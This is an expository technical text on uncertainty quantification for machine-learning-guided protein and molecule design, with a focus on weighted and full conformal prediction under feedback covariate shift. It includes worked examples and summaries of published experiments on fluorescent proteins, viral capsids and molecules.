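So far we have assumed that the law P(Y | X) stays fixed, which is reasonable for proteins because a protein's brightness doesn't depend on what anyone predicted. But predictions about people can influence the outcomes being predicted, which researchers call performative prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the property site Zillow, whose price estimates directly affect sale prices. The two situations differ in whether changing only the prediction, with the input held fixed, would change the outcome.

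Suppose a road will have a 30-minute delay if nobody publishes a forecast, and each minute of forecast delay keeps enough drivers away to shorten the real delay by half a minute. A forecast of 30 minutes then leads to a 15-minute delay. Reweighting past days can't correct this error, because drivers on those days had no forecast to react to.

A forecast of 20 minutes, however, comes true. In the 1950s the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon argued that a forecast can, in principle, come true even if it affects the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that their argument requires only that the outcome change continuously with the prediction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that calibrated predictions can always be found efficiently when predictions affect outcomes, but warns that they aren't always desirable.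 For example, a forecast that a bank will fail could be accurate because it caused a run on the bank.

The overlap between feedback covariate shift and performative prediction depends on how broadly one defines performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) includes any distribution shift that results from deploying a model, so a deployment that changes only the inputs can be an example of both. Even a protein laboratory could break the fixed-law assumption. If technicians repeated the assay whenever a sequence predicted to be bright gave a low reading, the prediction would affect the recorded brightness.

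### How the shift relates to the optimizer's curse

The optimizer's curse can occur even when all the inputs are familiar, as the two-protein library shows. A shift in the inputs can also make predictions misleading when nobody selects on the predictor's errors, as happened with the older concrete in the engineering benchmark. Optimization usually causes both problems, and a short decomposition separates them.

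Let g(x) be the true average outcome for input x, and let f̄(x) be the average prediction for x over all the training sets that the engineer might have drawn. For the selected input X, the amount by which the prediction is too high is

f_D(X) − g(X) = [f_D(X) − f̄(X)] + [f̄(X) − g(X)].

The difference f_D(X) − f̄(X) is the error due to the particular training set drawn. Its average is zero if X is independent of the training data, as under standard covariate shift. If the optimizer picks the X with the highest prediction, the average is at least zero, by Smith and Winkler's proof with f̄ in place of the true values. The difference f̄(X) − g(X) is the systematic error at X, which averaging over training sets would not remove. It can be positive or negative, and it may be large where training data are sparse.

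Suppose the sequence has a predicted brightness of 3.4, predictors trained on redrawn training sets would give it 3.1 on average, and its true brightness is 2.6. Luck then accounts for 0.3 of the 0.8 error, and systematic error for the other 0.5. A second predictor fitted to fresh data would predict about 3.1, which removes the error due to luck but, as in the refugee simulation, leaves the systematic error.

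Testing on random held-out data can miss both parts of the error. Stanton and colleagues ran Bayesian optimization on two artificial functions of 20 variables. This method repeatedly picks new inputs using a Bayesian model's predictions and uncertainty. The initial data came from one randomly chosen region of the input space. The model's intervals had reasonable coverage on a random held-out part of the collected data, but their coverage varied widely on the inputs the optimizer chose.

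## How can coverage be restored when the design distribution is known?

An engineer who knows how the optimizer draws its proposals can correct her intervals without improving the predictor. She weights each calibration error by its likelihood ratio, so errors on sequences that the optimizer favours count for more. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method, weighted conformal prediction, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. It applies to standard covariate shift, which includes designed sequences if neither the predictor nor the optimizer has used the calibration data.

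Write w(x) for the likelihood ratio at input x. The engineer computes the n calibration scores as before but finds the cutoff q differently.

1. Compute w(Xᵢ) for each calibration example and w(x) for the designed input x.
2. Divide each ratio by the sum of all n + 1 ratios. This gives every example a share, and the shares add up to 1.
3. Assign each calibration example's share to its score. Assign the designed input's share to an infinite score, since its real score is unknown.
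4. Going up from the smallest score, add the shares until they reach 1 − α. The score at which this happens is q.

If all the ratios are equal, every share is 1/(n + 1) and q is the same as in ordinary split conformal prediction.

Suppose the engineer has 500 calibration sequences from a library in which 2% of sequences are heavily mutated. The optimizer proposes heavily mutated sequences half the time, and within each group its proposals follow the library's distribution. The ratio is 0.5/0.02 = 25 for heavily mutated sequences and 0.5/0.98 = 0.51 for the others. The shares for a heavily mutated design are as follows.

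| | Ratio | Number | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, few mutations | 0.51 | 490 | 47.6% |
| Calibration, many mutations | 25 | 10 | 47.6% |
| Designed sequence | 25 | 1 | 4.8% |

Suppose the errors on the 490 lightly mutated sequences are all below 0.6, and the errors on the ten heavily mutated ones are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 and 2.1. The ordinary cutoff is the 451st smallest error, which is below 0.6, so the interval would miss the true values of all ten heavily mutated sequences. In the weighted version, the lightly mutated sequences together have 47.6% of the weight and each heavily mutated one has 4.8%. Adding the weights from the smallest error up, the total passes 90% at the ninth of the ten larger errors, so the interval is the prediction plus or minus 1.7.

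This interval depends mostly on ten measurements. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the ratios divided by the sum of their squares, which gives 39 here. The 500 calibration sequences therefore determine the cutoff about as precisely as 39 unweighted ones would.

### Why the weights restore coverage

Imagine that someone gives the engineer all n + 1 examples with their outcomes, shuffled, and doesn't tell her which one the optimizer designed. If it was example i, then xᵢ came from the design distribution p̃ and all the other inputs came from the past distribution p. The probability of the data is then

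[p(x₁)p(y₁ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ₊₁)p(yₙ₊₁ | xₙ₊₁)] × p̃(xᵢ)/p(xᵢ).

The product in brackets is the same whichever example was the designed one. Only the last factor, the likelihood ratio w(xᵢ), differs. Given the shuffled data, the probability that example i was the designed one is therefore w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all the ratios, which is example i's share.

So the designed example's score is a random draw from the n + 1 scores, with the shares as probabilities. By definition, the draw has at least a 1 − α chance of being no larger than the cutoff, the score at which the cumulative shares reach 1 − α. The engineer can't compute this cutoff exactly because it depends on the designed example's unknown score. Treating that score as infinite can only raise the cutoff, so her interval still has at least 1 − α coverage.

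She needs the ratios only up to a constant factor, which cancels when she divides by their sum. This helps because design distributions often involve a constant that is hard to compute. Under the exponential rule, the probability of x is exp(λf(x)) divided by the sum of that expression over all possible sequences, and she can ignore the sum. She also doesn't need the library's probabilities if she draws sequences from the library process and keeps each one with probability proportional to exp(λf(x)), because the ratio is then proportional to that same expression.

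Ordinary split conformal coverage exceeds its target by at most 1/(n + 1) when there are no ties, but with unequal shares the excess can be as large as the largest share. Fannjiang and colleagues remove the excess by choosing at random between two cutoffs, with probabilities that make the coverage exactly 1 − α. However, two engineers with the same data can then report different sets.

### How much data an unusual input needs

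The interval is finite only if the calibration shares can reach 1 − α by themselves, so the designed input's share must be no more than α. If S is the sum of the calibration ratios, this means

w(x) / (S + w(x)) ≤ α, or S ≥ w(x)(1 − α)/α.

At α = 0.1 the right-hand side is 9w(x). Likelihood ratios average 1 over the past distribution, because the sum of p(x) × p̃(x)/p(x) over all inputs is the sum of p̃(x), which is 1. S is therefore about n, and the engineer needs roughly 9w(x) calibration examples. That is nine for an input with a ratio of 1, as in ordinary split conformal prediction, and about 900 for an input that is 100 times as likely under the design distribution as under the past one. At α = 0.05 the factor is 19 instead of 9, so the engineer needs about 1,900 for that second input.

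For the top-rated sequence in a random pool of 1,000, the ratio is typically around 500, which requires about 4,500 calibration sequences. This agrees with the four or five per candidate needed for the single best pick under Jin and Ren's method. The estimate can be too low if very rare inputs have very large ratios, because a typical calibration set contains none of those inputs and its ratios therefore average less than 1.

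The factor of nine is the number of calibration sequences that ordinary split conformal prediction would need from the region where the optimizer works. Suppose that region contains 1% of the library, and the optimizer picks sequences within it in the same proportions as the library. The ratio is then 100 inside the region and 0 outside, and about nine of 900 calibration sequences will fall inside.

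A method that guarantees 90% coverage without assumptions about the errors must sometimes return an infinite interval when there is too little data. If the engineer has only 100 calibration sequences, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them is in the region, and her data then contain no information about the size of errors there. If a method always returned a finite interval in these cases, nearly all of those intervals would miss if the true errors there were large enough, and coverage could be no higher than about 63%.

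The engineer can respond by measuring more sequences in the region, accepting a higher α, or lowering λ so that the optimizer stays closer to the library. She could also decline to predict for some inputs. One version of *KMM-CP* drops test inputs that have little support in the calibration data, while keeping at least the share the user chooses. Its coverage claims then apply only to the inputs it keeps.

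### Weights for data that shaped the design

Holding out calibration data leaves less for fitting the predictor, which matters when there are only a few hundred measurements. Full conformal prediction avoids this by using every example for both fitting and calibration. For each candidate outcome y of the new input x, the engineer adds (x, y) to the n measured examples as if she had measured it too. She then scores each of the n + 1 examples with a predictor fitted to the other n, and keeps y if the new example's score isn't unusually large compared with the rest.

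Conformal prediction for a designed input also needs weights, but one fixed likelihood ratio is no longer enough. The proof of weighted conformal prediction covers each case in which a different one of the n + 1 examples was the designed one. Under feedback, the training data differ from case to case, and so does the design distribution.

Fannjiang and colleagues therefore compute a separate ratio for each possibility. Write v(x; D) = p̃_D(x)/p(x) for the likelihood ratio at x when the optimizer has learned from the dataset D. For example i and candidate outcome y, let Dᵢ be the training data with example i removed and (x_test, y) put in its place. The weights are

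- v(Xᵢ; Dᵢ) for each training example i
- v(x_test; D) for the designed example.

The engineer divides each weight by the sum of the weights to get shares. To weight example i, she swaps it with the designed example, finds the design distribution that the swapped data would have produced, and works out how likely Xᵢ would have been under that distribution.

In the two-protein library, suppose the training readings are 2.3 and 2.1 for A and 1.9 and 2.0 for B. The optimizer proposes A, which has the higher average. The ratio is 2 for the proposed protein, because its probability rises from one half to one, and 0 for the other. The table shows the weights for two candidate values of the new reading of A.

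| Example treated as the designed one | If y = 2.2: averages of A and B in the remaining data | Weight | If y = 1.5: averages of A and B in the remaining data | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2.3 | 2.15 and 1.95 | 2 | 1.80 and 1.95 | 0 |
| A, 2.1 | 2.25 and 1.95 | 2 | 1.90 and 1.95 | 0 |
| B, 1.9 | 2.20 and 2.00 | 0 | 1.97 and 2.00 | 2 |
| B, 2.0 | 2.20 and 1.90 | 0 | 1.97 and 1.90 | 0 |
| A, y (the actual design) | 2.20 and 1.95 | 2 | 2.20 and 1.95 | 2 |

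If the new reading is 2.2, any of the three readings of A could have been the designed one, and they get equal weight. If the new reading is 1.5, the reading of 2.3 could not have been the designed one, because the training data would then have contained 2.1 and 1.5 for A, and the optimizer would have proposed B. Weights for standard covariate shift would give both earlier readings of A a weight of 2 whatever the value of y, so they don't account for the optimizer choosing A because of its high readings.

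Five examples are too few for a useful set in any case. A candidate y stays in the set whenever the designed example's share is greater than α. That share is at least a fifth for every y, so the set includes every candidate when α is below a fifth.

### The theorem and its proof

Let Sᵢ(y) be the score of example i when the predictor has learned from Dᵢ. With the absolute error as the score, this is the distance between Yᵢ and that predictor's estimate for Xᵢ. Let S_test(y) be the score of (x_test, y) under the predictor fitted to the original training data. The prediction set is

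C = { y : S_test(y) ≤ Q(y) },

where Q(y) is the smallest score at which the shares, added up from the smallest score, reach 1 − α.

Fannjiang and colleagues prove that, under feedback covariate shift, C contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α. As before, neither the predictor nor the optimizer may depend on the order of the training examples. For every possible training set, the design distribution must also assign zero probability to any set of inputs that has zero probability under the training input distribution. The result holds for any number of training examples and any type of predictor.

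The proof is the same as for standard covariate shift, except for one factor. If example i was the designed one, the probability of the shuffled data is the same product in brackets times v(xᵢ; all the other examples). This factor doesn't depend on the order of the other examples, so the probability that example i was the designed one is again its ratio divided by the sum of the ratios. When the candidate y equals the true outcome, Dᵢ is the set of all the other examples, so the engineer's shares equal these probabilities. The designed example's score is then a random draw with these probabilities, so with probability at least 1 − α it is at most Q(y) and the true outcome is in C.

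The shares have this meaning only when y is the true outcome, which is enough because the guarantee concerns only whether the set contains that outcome.

### The algorithm and its cost

The engineer can't test every real number as a candidate outcome, so she uses a grid that covers the values her assay can produce. She follows these steps for each designed sequence.

1. Compute v(x_test; D) from the predictor fitted to the original data.
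2. Pick a candidate outcome y from the grid.
3. For each training example i, fit the predictor to Dᵢ. Use it to compute the score Sᵢ(y) and the ratio v(Xᵢ; Dᵢ).
4. Compute S_test(y), convert the ratios to shares and find Q(y).
5. Keep y if S_test(y) is no more than Q(y), then return to step 2 with the next candidate.

Done naively, this means fitting (n + 1) × G predictors for a grid of G candidates. Fannjiang and colleagues used up to 384 training sequences and a grid of 111 values (0 to 2.2 in steps of 0.02) in their experiments on fluorescent proteins, so the naive approach would take up to 385 × 111, or about 43,000, fits for a single designed protein.

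Some predictors, such as ridge regression, need far fewer fits. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and its fitted coefficients are linear functions of the measured outcomes. Only one outcome in Dᵢ changes from one candidate y to the next, so the prediction for Xᵢ has the form aᵢ + bᵢy. The engineer finds aᵢ and bᵢ once for each example and uses them for every candidate, which reduces 43,000 fits to 385.

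The same shortcut works for Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method that returns a mean and a variance for each prediction. With its settings fixed, the mean is linear in y and the variance doesn't depend on y, so the shortcut also works for optimizers that use both. Neural networks have no such formula in general.

Besides refitting, the method requires computing the constant in the exponential rule for every swapped dataset, because each dataset produces a different design distribution. Under standard covariate shift, this constant cancels. Fannjiang and colleagues could compute each constant exactly because their library had only 8,192 sequences. For larger spaces, they suggest estimating it by random sampling. *Conformal Policy Control* describes exact computation over sequence space as generally infeasible unless the model splits a sequence's probability into simple factors, as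 autoregressive models do by generating one position at a time.

Using all the data with the weights for standard covariate shift takes less compute, but this approximation has no formal guarantee under feedback. Splitting the data keeps the guarantee and requires only one fit, but then only the held-out examples count towards the 9w(x) that the interval needs.

### Cheaper methods that still use all the data

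Prinster, Saria and Liu (2023), in *JAWS-X*, propose methods that require more computation than data splitting but less than full conformal prediction. These methods build on the jackknife+, a method for exchangeable data that fits n predictors, each on all but one of the n training examples.

For each example j, let f₋ⱼ be the predictor fitted without that example, and let Rⱼ be the absolute error of f₋ⱼ on it. For a new input x, each j gives a lower limit f₋ⱼ(x) − Rⱼ and an upper limit f₋ⱼ(x) + Rⱼ. The jackknife+ interval runs from roughly the α-quantile of the lower limits to the (1 − α)-quantile of the upper limits. The method uses the same n predictors for every new input and needs no grid of candidate outcomes.

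The price is a weaker guarantee of 1 − 2α, which comes from a counting argument. Take all n + 1 examples, including the new one. For each pair, fit a predictor without either of them and compare its errors on the two. Call an example strange if its error is the larger one in at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of its comparisons. A strange example then has the smaller error in at most α(n + 1) − 1 comparisons. Every comparison between two strange examples has one with the smaller error, so if there are s strange examples,

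s(s − 1)/2 ≤ s(α(n + 1) − 1), which gives s ≤ 2α(n + 1) − 1.

The fraction of examples that are strange must be less than 2α. The interval misses only if the new example is strange, and under exchangeability the new example is no more likely to be strange than any other.

*JAWS* (2022) added likelihood ratios to the jackknife+ for standard covariate shift. JAWS-X extends this to feedback with a method called JAW-FCS, which gives example j a weight proportional to

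v(x; D without j) × v(Xⱼ; D without j).

Both ratios use the design distribution that the optimizer would have produced without example j, so computing them requires no predictors beyond the existing n. Prinster and colleagues state the same coverage guarantee, 1 − 2α. Guaranteeing 90% coverage therefore requires α = 0.05, although the jackknife+ usually achieves coverage close to 1 − α in practice.

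Two variants need even fewer fits. JAW-KLOO uses only K of the n leave-one-out predictors, such as those that leave out the K examples with the largest weights. It has the same guarantee, but its intervals tend to be too wide when K is small. WCV+ divides the training data into K folds and, for each fold, fits a predictor on the other folds. Its guarantee is lower than 1 − 2α by roughly the expected weight of the other examples in a fold, so the guarantee weakens if a few large folds carry most of the weight.

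The table compares the number of fits for 192 training sequences, 200 designed sequences and a grid of 111 candidate outcomes.

| Method | Predictors to fit | Guaranteed coverage | Uses all data for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conformal with feedback weights | 4,284,600 | 1 − α | Yes |
| The same, with ridge regression or a Gaussian process | 38,600 | 1 − α | Yes |
| JAW-FCS | 192 | 1 − 2α | Yes |
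| JAW-KLOO | K, at most 192 | 1 − 2α | Yes |
| WCV+ | K, at most 192 | Somewhat below 1 − 2α | Yes |
| Weighted split conformal | 1 | 1 − α | No |

*Efficient Approximate Predictive Inference Under Feedback Covariate Shift with Influence Functions* (Prinster, Saria and Liu, 2023) avoids refitting altogether by using derivatives of the training objective to estimate how the fitted parameters would change if one example were missing. For a small neural network trained on 192 proteins, this method took less than 3 minutes, compared with about 1 hour and 24 minutes for JAW-FCS. How errors in the approximation affect the guarantee is an open question.

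### What the guarantees depend on

All these guarantees assume that the engineer knows the likelihood ratios, which is a strong assumption in most applications of covariate shift, where nobody controls how the inputs change. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the ratio is often high-dimensional and that correct coverage requires knowing it exactly or approximating it well.

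Design problems are easier because the engineer chooses the optimizer. If the optimizer samples from an explicit formula, she knows the design distribution, and for other randomized searches she can estimate it from repeated runs. She often knows the past distribution too, since laboratories commonly create libraries by a specified random process, such as random substitutions in a natural protein. If she has to estimate either distribution, coverage depends on how accurate the estimate is.

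Useful intervals also require past data that cover the sequences the optimizer proposes. The theorem requires only that these sequences have some chance of appearing in the library, but if that chance is tiny, the interval can be infinite. Suppose a library mutates each of 100 positions with a probability of 2%. Sequences with exactly ten mutations make up only about 0.003% of the library. If the optimizer proposes only such sequences, in the same relative proportions as in the library, each is about 35,000 times as likely to be proposed as to appear in the library. A finite 90% interval would then require more than 300,000 calibration sequences, and even more if the optimizer concentrated on a few of these sequences.

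Finally, the relationship between input and outcome must stay the same. Suppose the laboratory replaces its instrument before testing the designs, and the new one reads 0.5 lower for every protein. The old errors then no longer show how far off the predictions will be, whatever weights the engineer uses. In the proof, the product in brackets would no longer be the same for every choice of the designed example. The engineer can check for such a change by measuring some of the old sequences again alongside the new designs.

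## How well do the corrected intervals work in design problems?

The theorems guarantee coverage if the engineer knows the likelihood ratios, but the intervals may still be too wide to help her choose a protein. Finding out how wide they are in practice requires testing them on designs with known true values, and nobody has measured most of the sequences an optimizer might propose. Fannjiang and colleagues therefore simulated design within datasets of proteins that other researchers had already measured.

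### Fluorescent proteins

The first dataset comes from two parent fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. At each position, a variant has the amino acid of one parent or the other, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 variants. An earlier study measured each variant's brightness at a red and a blue wavelength, so there are two separate design problems. For each setting, Fannjiang and colleagues ran 2,000 trials of the following steps.

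1. Draw 96, 192 or 384 training sequences uniformly at random, and add simulated measurement noise.
2. Fit a ridge regression to the effects of single positions and pairs of positions.
3. Draw one designed sequence with probability proportional to exp(λ × prediction), where λ is 0, 2, 4 or 6.
4. Build a 90% interval with the feedback weights, and check whether it contains the design's measured brightness.

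A higher λ leads to brighter proteins. Most random variants have a blue brightness below 0.5, but at λ = 4 and above many designs reach about 1.5, close to the dataset's maximum of 1.6.

Coverage for the blue designs stayed close to 90% and never exceeded 92.4%. This is reassuring but not surprising, because the experiment met every assumption of the theorem, including that the likelihood ratios are known exactly.

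The intervals narrowed with more training data and widened as λ increased. With 96 training sequences at λ = 4, or with 96 or 192 at λ = 6, many intervals contained the entire range from the dimmest variant to the brightest. An interval that wide is almost certain to contain the true value, but it doesn't help the engineer predict how bright her design will be.

The best λ depended on the colour. Fannjiang and colleagues counted how often the lower end of a design's interval was above the true brightness of mKate2, one of the two parents. Raising λ increases the prediction, which raises the lower end, but it also widens the interval, which lowers it. With 384 training sequences, the blue intervals widened slowly, so the count kept rising up to λ = 6. The red intervals widened so quickly that the count fell once λ exceeded 2. The average prediction for red designs rose throughout, so an engineer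 could not have detected this drop from the predictions alone.

Fannjiang and colleagues also tried the weights for standard covariate shift, which take less computation but ignore the feedback and have no guarantee here. These weights usually gave wider intervals and coverage above the target, especially with little training data or a high λ. No theorem shows that coverage can't fall below the target, so these weights could give too little coverage in another problem.

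### Viral capsids

The second experiment had enough data to hold out calibration examples. Gene therapies often use the protein shell, or capsid, of the adeno-associated virus to carry DNA into cells, but many altered shells fail to package any DNA. An earlier project had measured packaging for about 8.5 million sequences that vary at seven neighbouring positions. Fannjiang and colleagues held out one million of these and trained a neural network on the rest.

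Their optimizer designed a random library instead of individual sequences. It set the probabilities of the four DNA letters at each of 21 sites so that the library matched the exponential rule as closely as possible. Laboratories can synthesize such libraries cheaply, and the probability of any sequence is the product of its letters' probabilities.

Fannjiang and colleagues used 10,000 of the held-out sequences as calibration data. To get designs with known outcomes, they selected from the other 990,000, keeping each sequence with a probability that made the selected sequences a sample from the designed library. This left several thousand designs per trial at λ = 1 but fewer than ten at λ = 7. The results are averages over 500 trials.

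Coverage was very close to 90% at every λ from 1 to 7. Between λ = 1 and λ = 4, the average size of the finite prediction sets hardly changed, and almost no sets were infinite. Both the average size and the share of infinite sets started to rise at λ = 5, and at λ = 7 more than 17% of designs had an infinite set. By the 9w(x) rule, 10,000 calibration sequences can give a finite set only when the likelihood ratio is below roughly 1,100. Those designs were therefore at least about a thousand times as likely in the designed library as in the original one.

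An infinite set always contains the true value. If 17% of the sets are infinite and overall coverage is 90%, the finite sets cover the true value about 88% of the time (0.73/0.83). The shortfall from 90% is small here, but it would grow with the share of infinite sets.

Fannjiang and colleagues conclude that λ = 4 or 5 gives an acceptable balance between high predictions and uncertainty. But an engineer who picks λ by comparing intervals this way loses the strict guarantee.

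### Screening individual candidates

She could instead run the optimizer aggressively and screen its proposals afterwards. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, uses weighted conformal prediction to give each candidate a lower bound and accepts the candidate only if that bound is above a target value. The score is the amount by which the predictor overshot, divided by its estimated uncertainty, because only overestimates matter for a lower bound. Choi assumes an exponential design distribution, so the weights are proportional to exp(prediction/T), where the temperature T is the inverse of λ.

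Choi tested the corrected intervals on an artificial function of one variable. The candidates included a region where the true values were high and another where the predictor greatly overestimated them. The optimizer drew 300 candidates in each of 40 repetitions. The target was 1.45, and the bounds had a nominal coverage of 90%.

| Rule for accepting a candidate | Share accepted | Accepted but below target | Coverage of the bounds |
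|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction above target | 100% | 59.0% | – |
| Ordinary conformal bound above target | 50.0% | 22.7% | 41.6% |
| Weighted conformal bound above target | 16.7% | 0.4% | 99.0% |

Ignoring the shift more than halved the coverage, with a spread of 30 percentage points between repetitions. The weighted bounds were much more conservative than necessary. At a nominal coverage of 95%, they certified only 0.3% of the candidates. At a nominal 80%, they certified 28.5%, and the actual coverage was 93.8%.

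This is weak evidence about real design problems, because Choi wrote both the true function and the predictor as formulas and gave the method the true temperature of 0.35. The paper's procedure for estimating the temperature gave values that were too low, which made most of the bounds useless. Choi calls this failure conservative, but overestimating the temperature is not conservative. As the estimate rises, the weights become more equal and the method approaches the ordinary bound, which has 41.6% coverage.

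The theorem requires past data wherever the optimizer might propose a candidate. The candidates lie between 1.55 and 3.0, beyond the predictor's training range, which ends at 1.5. Choi doesn't state where the calibration inputs lie, so it is unclear whether they meet this requirement.

Even with perfect weights, the guarantee applies to a random candidate from the optimizer and not to the accepted ones. The failures could be concentrated among the accepted candidates, as in the HIV screen. That did not happen in Choi's test, where almost every accepted candidate met the target. For a guarantee on the accepted set, Choi suggests passing the candidates to a weighted version of conformal selection.

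### Choosing a whole design procedure

An engineer who plans to make hundreds of designs may not need a guarantee for any single one, as long as enough of them work. Fannjiang and Park (2025) therefore evaluate design procedures as a whole in *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design*. The engineer lists the configurations she is considering, such as 100 values of λ or several optimizers combined with several predictors. She also defines success, for example as an average brightness of at least τ across the designs, or as at least 10% of them being brighter than the natural protein.

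For each configuration, the method estimates the true average of the designs from their predictions and a correction:

estimate = average of f(x̃) over the designs + average of w(x)(y − f(x)) over held-out data.

Here f is the predictor, x̃ is a designed sequence, (x, y) is a held-out sequence with its measurement, and w is the likelihood ratio. The correction is the average error on held-out data, weighted by w to match the average error on designs. So if the ratios are correct, the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the predictor is.

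For each configuration, the method then computes a p-value, the probability of an estimate at least this high if the true average were only τ. It selects every configuration whose p-value is at most α divided by the number of configurations. This is a Bonferroni correction, so with probability at least 1 − α every selected configuration succeeds. The engineer can then choose any selected configuration, so picking λ after looking at the results is no longer a problem.

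Suppose the designs for one λ have an average prediction of 3.4 and the weighted correction is −0.5, so the estimate is 2.9. If τ = 2.6 and the standard error is 0.08, the estimate is 3.75 standard errors above τ and the p-value is about 0.00009. With 100 configurations and α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.001, so she selects this λ. An optimizer that chooses designs further from the data produces more uneven ratios and a larger standard error. With a standard error of 0.15, the same estimate would have a p-value of 0.023, and she would not select the configuration.

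Fannjiang and Park first tested the method on a protein called GB1, using measured binding strengths for all 160,000 variants at four positions. They considered 101 temperatures for an optimizer that designs random libraries, with 5,000 sequences for training and 5,000 held out. The likelihood ratios were known. For every target, the method selected at least one failing temperature in less than the allowed 10% of 500 trials. It selected at least one temperature in every trial for a wide range of targets, but in fewer trials as the targets became more ambitious.

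The same tests, run on the predictions alone as if these were measurements, selected at least one failing temperature in every trial for most targets, even though this predictor had trained on all 10,000 sequences. Recalibrating the predictor's uncertainty on the held-out data, without allowing for the shift, was just as unreliable. A version built from conformal prediction sets had a similar guarantee to the new method but never selected anything, apparently because sets that cover individual designs are too wide to support conclusions about averages.

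In the second test the ratios were unknown, so Fannjiang and Park estimated them with a classifier. The task was to design RNA sequences of 50 letters that bind to a target, with 78 configurations built from five optimizers and three predictors. Training sequences had an average binding score of 0.28. Once the target score exceeded 0.32, the method's error rate rose above the allowed 10% and its guarantee no longer held. The failures were mild, since the selected configurations usually came close to the target score, and the method still did much better than using the predictions alone.

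### When the ratios are estimates

As in the RNA test, many engineers have to estimate the density ratio, because their optimizer has no formula for the probability of a design or their past data come from an archive with no known distribution. A common solution is to train a classifier to tell past inputs from designed ones. If the two groups are the same size and the classifier gives an input a 90% probability of being a design, the estimated ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Another solution is to estimate the two densities separately, by smoothing over the observed inputs, and divide the design density by the past one.

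Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès proved that using an inaccurate ratio lowers coverage by at most half the average absolute error in the ratio, where the average is over the past distribution. Pournaderi (2026) cites this result in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*.

In the library where 2% of sequences are heavily mutated and the optimizer proposes such sequences half the time, the true ratios are 25 for heavily mutated sequences and 0.51 for the rest. If the engineer estimates them as 15 and 0.71, half the average error is ½(0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.20), or about 0.2, so a nominal 90% interval could have coverage as low as 70%.

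The actual loss is often smaller than this limit. Her weights would be right for an optimizer that proposed heavily mutated sequences 30% of the time. If all the misses occur on those sequences, her intervals miss a third of them, or 10% of that optimizer's proposals. The real optimizer proposes heavily mutated sequences half the time, so the miss rate is about 17% and coverage is about 83%. If she had overestimated the ratio for these sequences, her intervals would have been too wide.

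*KMM-CP* compares several estimators on real molecules. Each test set contains the 15% of molecules least like the average of its dataset, so the shift is fixed and no optimizer is involved. The table shows the gap between target and actual coverage, in percentage points, averaged over targets from 50% to 90%.

| Property | No weights | Smoothed densities | Classifier | Kernel mean matching | Same, on half the molecules |
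|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes mutations | 16.6 | 13.7 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Toxicity (Tox21) | 40.9 | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Enters the brain | 42.4 | 36.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Heart toxicity | 3.4 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Activity against HIV | 18.5 | 29.1 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Bad weights can make the gap larger than it would be with no weights. On the HIV data, the classifier and the smoothed densities each increased it by more than ten points. Both methods can give a few calibration molecules enormous weights, so the interval depends on a handful of errors. Kernel mean matching, the method *KMM-CP* proposes, chooses weights between 0 and 30 that make the calibration molecules resemble the test molecules on average across many features, without estimating the ratio directly. It had the smallest gap of the three methods on four of the five datasets.

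The last column, which looks best, covers only the half of the test molecules that most resemble the calibration data. An optimizer tends to propose molecules that resemble it less. Even on the easier half, the gap for predicting whether a molecule enters the brain was 21 points.

Capping large ratios can help even when the exact ratios are known. Pournaderi considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of past data but 1% of new inputs, with a ratio of about 21. Capping the ratio at 1 almost ignores the shift, but it lowers coverage by at most one percentage point because the shift moves only about 1% of the new inputs. An engineer who wants 95% coverage can cap the ratio and aim for 96%, which avoids intervals that depend on a few heavily weighted examples. This is often worthwhile when the calibration set is small, though the exact ratios eventually do better as the set grows.

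Pournaderi also studies the coverage that individual calibration sets give. In simulations with known ratios and 2,000 calibration examples, about half of the sets gave coverage below the stated 95%, as expected when a guarantee holds only on average. Raising the target coverage by a computable margin brought nearly all of them up to 95%. This also worked with ratios estimated by logistic regression, but the simulated shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. A kernel estimate of the ratios with five input variables was not accurate enough.

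Estimation errors can compound when a guarantee covers a whole batch. In *ConfHit*, Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun (2026) certify that a batch of generated molecules contains at least one that works. They mix the batch with past molecules known to be inactive, reshuffle the mixture many times, and check how often a random batch contains a prediction as high as the best one in the real batch. They weight each shuffle by the product of its molecules' likelihood ratios. If the estimated ratio is 10% too high for generated molecules relative to past ones, the product for a batch of 15 is too high by a factor of about four.

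Laghuvarapu and colleagues prove that false certifications become more likely when the weights are too small for high-scoring shuffles or too large for low-scoring ones. They recommend three checks:

- Compare the weighted average of some feature, such as molecular weight, in the past data with its average among the designs. The two should be close.
- Split the past data into two dissimilar groups and treat one as if it were new. Its labels are known, so the error rate is too.
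- Change the estimated ratios by plausible amounts and see whether the conclusion still holds.

None of these can prove that the ratios are right. The first, for example, can miss an error in a feature that nobody compared.

In the researchers' own tests on five generative models, error rates stayed near or below the target when estimated ratios were used as weights, but exceeded it for some models without weights. In a search for molecules that bind to a given protein, the method could cut batches of 15 molecules to about four on average at a 10% error level.

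### Tests in the laboratory

None of these papers reports making and measuring a newly designed molecule. In the fluorescence, capsid and GB1 experiments, the designs came from variants that laboratories had already measured. Software supplied the true values for the RNA sequences and for the molecules in *ConfHit*. *ConfHit* lists the lack of laboratory confirmation as a limitation.

These simulations also exclude changes in how designs are measured. The simulated designs and the training data came from the same experiments, but a laboratory would test new designs later, perhaps with different reagents or a recalibrated instrument.

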